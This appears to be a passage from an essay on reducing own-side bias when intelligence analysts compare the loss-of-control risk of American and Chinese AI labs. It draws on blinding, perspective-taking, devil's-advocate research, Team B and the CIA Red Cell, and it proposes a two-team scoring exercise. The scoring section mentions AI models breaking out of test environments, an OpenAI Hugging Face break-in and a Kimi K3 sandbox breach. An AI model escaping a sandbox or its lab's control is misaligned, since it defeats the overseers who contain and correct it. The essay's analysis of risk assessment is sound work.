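Analysts usually have to learn the source eventually, but an agency could withhold it until they have read the evidence. The ballot experiments by Little and Nunnari give mixed support for this approach, since delay weakened the influence of an assigned side but not of a party's endorsement. Delay may work better against a newly assigned role than against a long-held loyalty, and nationality is more like the latter.

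For AI, testers could remove the names from the safety results of two labs, one of them Chinese, and have analysts estimate the risk of losing control of each system. The analysts would then learn which lab was which and could revise their estimates. An analyst who raised the Chinese system's risk from 12% to 20% would have to justify the increase with a reason other than the lab's nationality, such as that nobody outside the lab could check its logs.

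Even with the names removed, specialists may recognise a model from its style or test scores. The people who remove the names also have to decide which other details would identify the lab, and removing some of them, such as the lab's refusal of an inspection, would hide relevant information. Blinding is the wrong method for judging hostile use, because nobody can estimate how likely a government is to attack without knowing which government it is.

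### Taking the rival's perspective

Another approach is to ask analysts to imagine how the situation looks to the rival. Doing so might have shown American analysts how threatening Able Archer could look to the Soviets. An American official could describe how Claude Mythos looks from Beijing.

In the most relevant experiment, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested perspective-taking in surveys of the Chinese and American publics. They concluded that scholars had overstated its benefits, and that it can backfire when people feel the other side threatens their identity or goals. An American who imagines how Chinese leaders see American AI might conclude that they are frightened and should be reassured, or that they are desperate to catch up and should be stopped. The surveys covered US-China rivalry in general, so they don't show how perspective-taking affects estimates of AI risk.

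Perspective-taking can also lead back to mirror-imaging if the analyst knows little about the other side. Artner and colleagues describe an intelligence paper that set out several scenarios from a foreign government's viewpoint. They couldn't tell whether the agencies had information that the government was considering those scenarios or whether analysts had made them up. Readers need to know which, because an American analyst's guess about what Chinese officials think may reflect American assumptions.

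## Devil's advocates, red teams and rival estimates

In organised dissent, an agency appoints a person or team to argue against a judgement before officials act on it. This means someone other than the analyst checks her work, which doesn't happen when she fills in a matrix or imagines the rival's view.

| Form | Who argues | What it is meant to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A group member assigned to attack the group's view, whatever she believes | Agreement that comes too easily |
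| Dialectical inquiry | A group member assigned to attack the view and defend a different one | Easy agreement and a lack of alternatives |
| Sincere dissent | Someone who really disagrees | Easy agreement |
| Red team | A separate group that argues as the rival would, or attacks the house view | Failure to see what the rival sees |
| Rival estimate | A second team that draws its own conclusions from the same evidence | Assumptions that the official team shares |

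Devil's advocates, red teams and rival estimates can each reduce own-side bias or increase it, depending on which side's labs the dissenter criticizes. Persuading American officials that American labs are riskier than they thought narrows the gap those officials see between American and Chinese AI, while persuading them of the same about Chinese labs widens it.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her fiercest critics, the journalist Christopher Hitchens. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), and she thinks inviting a real critic was a better idea than appointing a devil's advocate.

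Earlier research mostly favours assigning a devil's advocate. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had improved groups' performance compared with relying on experts without organised conflict. Devil's advocacy therefore has better experimental support than ACH.

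Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. In her first experiment, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each participant chose how much compensation the victim should get for pain and suffering, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the other three people were scripted.

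In some groups, all three of these people agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for much higher compensation, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. She made the same arguments in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position, as if they had been preparing a defence.

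*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate is more useful when people know she believes what she is saying. Groups discussed a management problem and then suggested as many solutions as they could. The dissenter always made the same comments, but some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with her assigned position, some knew that she disagreed, and some didn't know her view. What they knew about her view made no difference. People produced more and better solutions after sincere dissent than after any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy.

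Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a devil's advocate who is playing a part, since they can't change her mind. The advocate may also try less hard. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that she has little to gain from pressing an unpopular case.

These results don't contradict Schwenk's. He compared having a devil's advocate with not having one, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, so a devil's advocate could be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. Nemeth also measured people's thoughts and ideas rather than their accuracy, which couldn't be scored because there is no correct award for pain and suffering.

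None of this research measured own-side bias, but it suggests that a frontier lab shouldn't rely on an executive who has been told to argue that its models are more dangerous than a competitor's. Her colleagues might just rehearse their reasons for disagreeing. The lab would probably do better to listen to an engineer who already believes its models are more dangerous, and Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have plenty of engineers with serious doubts about their own models.

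### The attempt after the 1973 war

US intelligence agencies considered making devil's advocacy routine after they failed to predict the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The CIA's director, William Colby, wanted an automatic challenge to whatever view analysts agreed on. Early in 1974 his staff tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China specialists from across the agencies, and by November they had used one at least twice more.

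That month, the staff asked senior intelligence managers about a permanent arrangement. Most opposed it, for several reasons:

- Analysts could settle disagreements better among themselves, early in the drafting.
- Many papers had deadlines too short for another round of argument.
- Policymakers wouldn't know what to do with a second opinion that the agencies themselves didn't believe.
- A devil's advocate would drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knew she was playing a role.

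The last objection anticipated Nemeth's experiments by more than two decades. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, added that majorities are sometimes wrong but it would be rash to assume they always are.

In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal that a senior officer act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do great damage if wrong. There is no record that he acted on it. The idea survived in smaller experiments, and in 1977 a CIA study concluded that a devil's advocate had been very useful on one national estimate.

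Estimates of a rival's AI would meet all three of the proposal's conditions. But the proposal was about the agencies' judgements of other countries, so its devil's advocate would have had no reason to argue that an American system was more dangerous than people thought.

### How Team B worked

The best-known rival estimate came about because the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which later criticised the estimates of Able Archer, believed the agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear weapons. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to approve a competing analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off, but it asked again in April 1976, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

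The agencies' own analysts, known as Team A, were already preparing that year's estimate. Team B was three panels of outsiders who could see the same secret evidence. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives. People who talk about "Team B" usually mean the objectives panel, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard.

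The Team B panel had to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested. It was not asked to look for a case that they were less so. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

Pipes's panel included Paul Nitze, Paul Wolfowitz and several generals, one of whom, Daniel Graham, had run Colby's experiments with devil's advocates. Unlike devil's advocates, the panel's members were sincere dissenters, the kind of critic that Nemeth would later recommend. They had twelve weeks at most, and admitted that this was too short.

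Pipes's panel mainly criticized official analysts for mirror-imaging, which it called "perhaps the single gravest cause" of misunderstanding. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Analysts also assumed that the Soviets built weapons largely in response to American ones and would rather spend the money on civilians. The panel blamed these mistakes on too much attention to satellite photographs and other technical evidence, and too little to what Soviet officers wrote about strategy.

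The panel reached much darker conclusions about what the Soviet Union wanted:

- Its ultimate goal was worldwide dominance, and détente was a way of pursuing it.
- Its leaders seemed to have decided that a nuclear war could be fought and won.
- They sought superiority in every branch of the military and might believe it was within reach.
- The danger could peak in the fairly near future, perhaps between 1980 and 1983.

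The report also says that it does not attempt a net assessment. It mentions American forces only to put some Soviet programmes in perspective. Nobody on the panel was assigned to ask how American weapons looked to the Soviets.

### What the reviewers concluded

In February 1977 the intelligence director's own staff checked the report against official estimates going back to 1960. Their draft, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), took the criticisms one at a time:

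| Criticism of the official estimates | Staff's finding |
|---|---|
| They neglected evidence such as Soviet military writing | True of the late 1960s, but analysts had paid more attention to it since |
| They relied on mirror-imaging | Upheld for missile forces and, to a degree, for civil defence and the limits that cost placed on Soviet forces; rejected for some other weapons |
| They judged each Soviet weapon in isolation | Valid |
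| They compared US and Soviet strength without supporting analysis | Partly valid; in several recent estimates, about half of the comparisons had reasonable support |
| They played down the threat to suit American policy | Hard to accept; ordinary misjudgement could explain the errors |

The clearest case was the missile forces, where analysts had expected Soviet leaders to be satisfied with rough equality, as the staff thought Americans would be. The staff concluded that Soviet military writing available at the time would have suggested otherwise.

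The reviewers were much less impressed by the panel's alternative to the official view. They had hoped Pipes's panel would document it well, but found it "asserted, not documented". They also called the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". The reviewers belonged to the organisation under attack and had a reason to dismiss the report, so their agreement with much of its criticism is more convincing.

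The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the procedure the following year. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), approved of bringing in outside critics and praised the two technical panels, whose members had exchanged ideas constructively with the official analysts. But it concluded that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies had also made the debate less equal by sending fairly junior specialists to face famous opponents.

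Three senators on the committee added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had refused to judge which side was right, and argued that nobody could say whose work was better without that judgment.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended choosing people who disagreed with the official view, because the purpose was to find out why that view had been wrong. He noted that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for letting critics choose a side, but in 1976 the board had already decided which way the official estimates were wrong, and it set up no panel to argue that they exaggerated the threat.

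### Checking the forecasts

Moynihan thought each side should be judged by how well it predicted and explained events. Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War can be used to test the two sides' estimates of missile accuracy. Accuracy mattered to American analysts because an accurate missile could destroy American missiles in their silos, as a country planning a first strike would want to do. They measured it by the distance from the target within which half the warheads would land, so a smaller figure means a more dangerous missile.

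Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compares the American estimates with the Soviet figures:

| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First to carry several separately aimed warheads, estimate before Team B | 470 metres | 650–700 metres |
| The same missiles, estimate after Team B | About 400 metres | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |

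The official analysts had already overrated the accuracy of the first missiles, and they overrated it more after the Team B exercise. This conflicts with Garthoff's view that analysts underrated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. The Senate committee praised two technical panels, one of which covered missile accuracy. But the committee was judging how well the panels worked with the official analysts, and a courteous, productive discussion can still make an estimate worse.

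The larger error about the improved missiles also seems to have arisen because American analysts mistook them for a more advanced generation that they had not expected until the early or mid-1980s.

In 1981 a national estimate reported that a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80% of America's Minuteman missiles. According to Podvig, Soviet forces barely had that capability in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Pipes's panel had suggested that the danger would peak between 1980 and 1983, but at least in this respect it did not.

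The panel's claims about Soviet intentions are harder to check. Podvig describes a fierce debate among Soviet leaders in the late 1960s and early 1970s over whether to keep vulnerable missiles, which would be useful mainly for striking first, or to build ones that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose survivable missiles, based in hardened silos. After the Cold War, senior Soviet officers testified that their country had not sought the ability to strike first or to fight and win a nuclear war.

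Those officers had reason to defend their own side, and Podvig accepts that their word isn't enough without documents. But the missiles' poor accuracy fits what they said. So although official analysts were wrong to assume that the Soviets would stop at equality in numbers, they may have been closer to the truth than Pipes's panel about what the missiles were for. An analyst can reach a correct conclusion by mirror-imaging, so showing that she mirror-imaged doesn't prove her conclusion wrong.

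Team B still has defenders. The think tank NIPP reprinted parts of the report in 2025 and wrote that some of the faults the report identified persist in American assessments of rivals. That may be true, but the reprint omits the sentence saying that members were chosen for their sombre views, which readers need to judge the panel's conclusions.

### How one-sided dissent can increase the bias

Team B shows how an exercise meant to correct mirror-imaging can produce own-side bias. Suppose the evidence supports a 15% risk of losing control of a Chinese lab's system and a 10% risk for an American lab's. American analysts who assume that the Chinese lab works much like American labs would put both risks at 10%, a bias of 5 points in China's favour.

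The government then appoints a panel of people who already think Chinese AI is especially dangerous. The panel correctly points out that the analysts were mirror-imaging and persuades them to raise the Chinese figure to 30%, but nobody reconsiders the American figure. The gap is now 20 points, 15 more than the evidence supports. This bias is three times as large as the original one and runs in the opposite direction.

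More generally, suppose critics of the rival's system persuade officials to add *x* points to its risk, and critics of their own side's system persuade them to add *y* points. Then:

new bias = old bias + *x* − *y*

In an exercise like Team B, nobody argues against the home side, so *y* is zero. If the panel adds even slightly more than the evidence supports, the bias will grow in the home side's favour, unless officials started out too trusting of the rival.

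A presidential commission drew a similar conclusion in 2005, after US agencies had wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The commission recommended formal teams of contrarians, but warned against having them argue only for a harder line, as Team B had.

### The CIA's Red Cell

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, ordered the agency to set up a "red cell" to think unconventionally about important questions. It was working within days. The Red Cell writes occasional papers to provoke thought, and they don't represent the agency's official judgement. In March 2003, for example, the cell considered what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile.

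This avoids one of the objections from 1974, since policymakers know they are reading a provocation and not a second official forecast. It also makes the cell hard to evaluate, because a paper could be wrong about Saddam and still make analysts notice a possibility they had missed. It would be more useful to measure whether the official estimates became more accurate after analysts read the cell's papers, but there is no public evidence about that.

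There is also no public evidence on whether the Red Cell reduces own-side bias. Its methods would suit a paper written from the viewpoint of a worried official in Beijing on how an American lab might lose control of its model, but American labs are well outside its usual subjects.

### A two-way exercise for AI

A fairer exercise would have critics of both sides. A US agency could set up two teams of equal size and similar seniority, and give them equal time. One would make the case against an American lab that a well-informed Chinese critic might make, while the other would make the American case against a Chinese lab. Each team would argue as strongly as the evidence allowed.

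If both teams exaggerate by about the same amount, *x* and *y* cancel out and the comparison stays fair. But both risks would still look too high, so officials should use the exercise to compare the two labs, not to decide how dangerous either one is.

Both teams would fill in the same scoring sheet, which the agency would write before anyone saw the evidence. For loss of control, it might look like this, with invented scores from 0 (no concern) to 4 (grave concern):

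| Question | American lab | Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model broken out of a test environment? | 2 | 4 |
| How quickly can the lab stop a model? | 1 | Unknown |
| Have independent testers seen the failed tests? | 3 | 4 |
| Can the safety staff block a release? | 3 | 3 |

A reviewer would start with the rows where the scores differ. If the teams gave OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in a 2 and the Kimi K3 sandbox breach a 4, they would have to justify the gap by a difference in what the models did or how the labs responded, and could not cite the fact that Kimi's lab is Chinese.

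"Unknown" needs its own entry because people may fill in a blank by assuming the worst about a rival and the best about themselves. The agency could also run the exercise twice, first with only public evidence about both labs and then with everything it has. If the gap between the labs grew sharply in the second round, reviewers could check whether the secret evidence supported the change or whether the agency just had more of it about one lab.

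Hostile use needs a separate sheet, which could ask how likely each government is to use its system against the same third country.

The weakest part of this design is the team that speaks for China. Americans playing Chinese critics would be devil's advocates, with all the problems that Nemeth found, and they might slip into mirror-imaging. The team would be stronger if it recruited people who sincerely doubt American labs, including former employees, and worked from what Chinese specialists have written. It would be better still if a Chinese institution ran the same exercise and the two countries exchanged scoring sheets, although neither would want to reveal its labs' failed tests.

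The teams must also be equally persuasive. If the agency puts famous experts on the team that criticises China and junior analysts on the other, it will repeat the mismatch of 1976.

Nobody has tested this exercise. Researchers could do so with two invented labs, one American and one Chinese, that have equally good safeguards and equally bad incidents, so analysts should rate their loss-of-control risk as equal. Some analysts would read only an ordinary report on both labs, others would also read a Team B-style attack on the Chinese lab, and the rest would read the report and attacks on both labs. All of them would then estimate each lab's risk. If the analysts who read both attacks saw as large a gap as those who read only the report, the second team would not be worth paying for.
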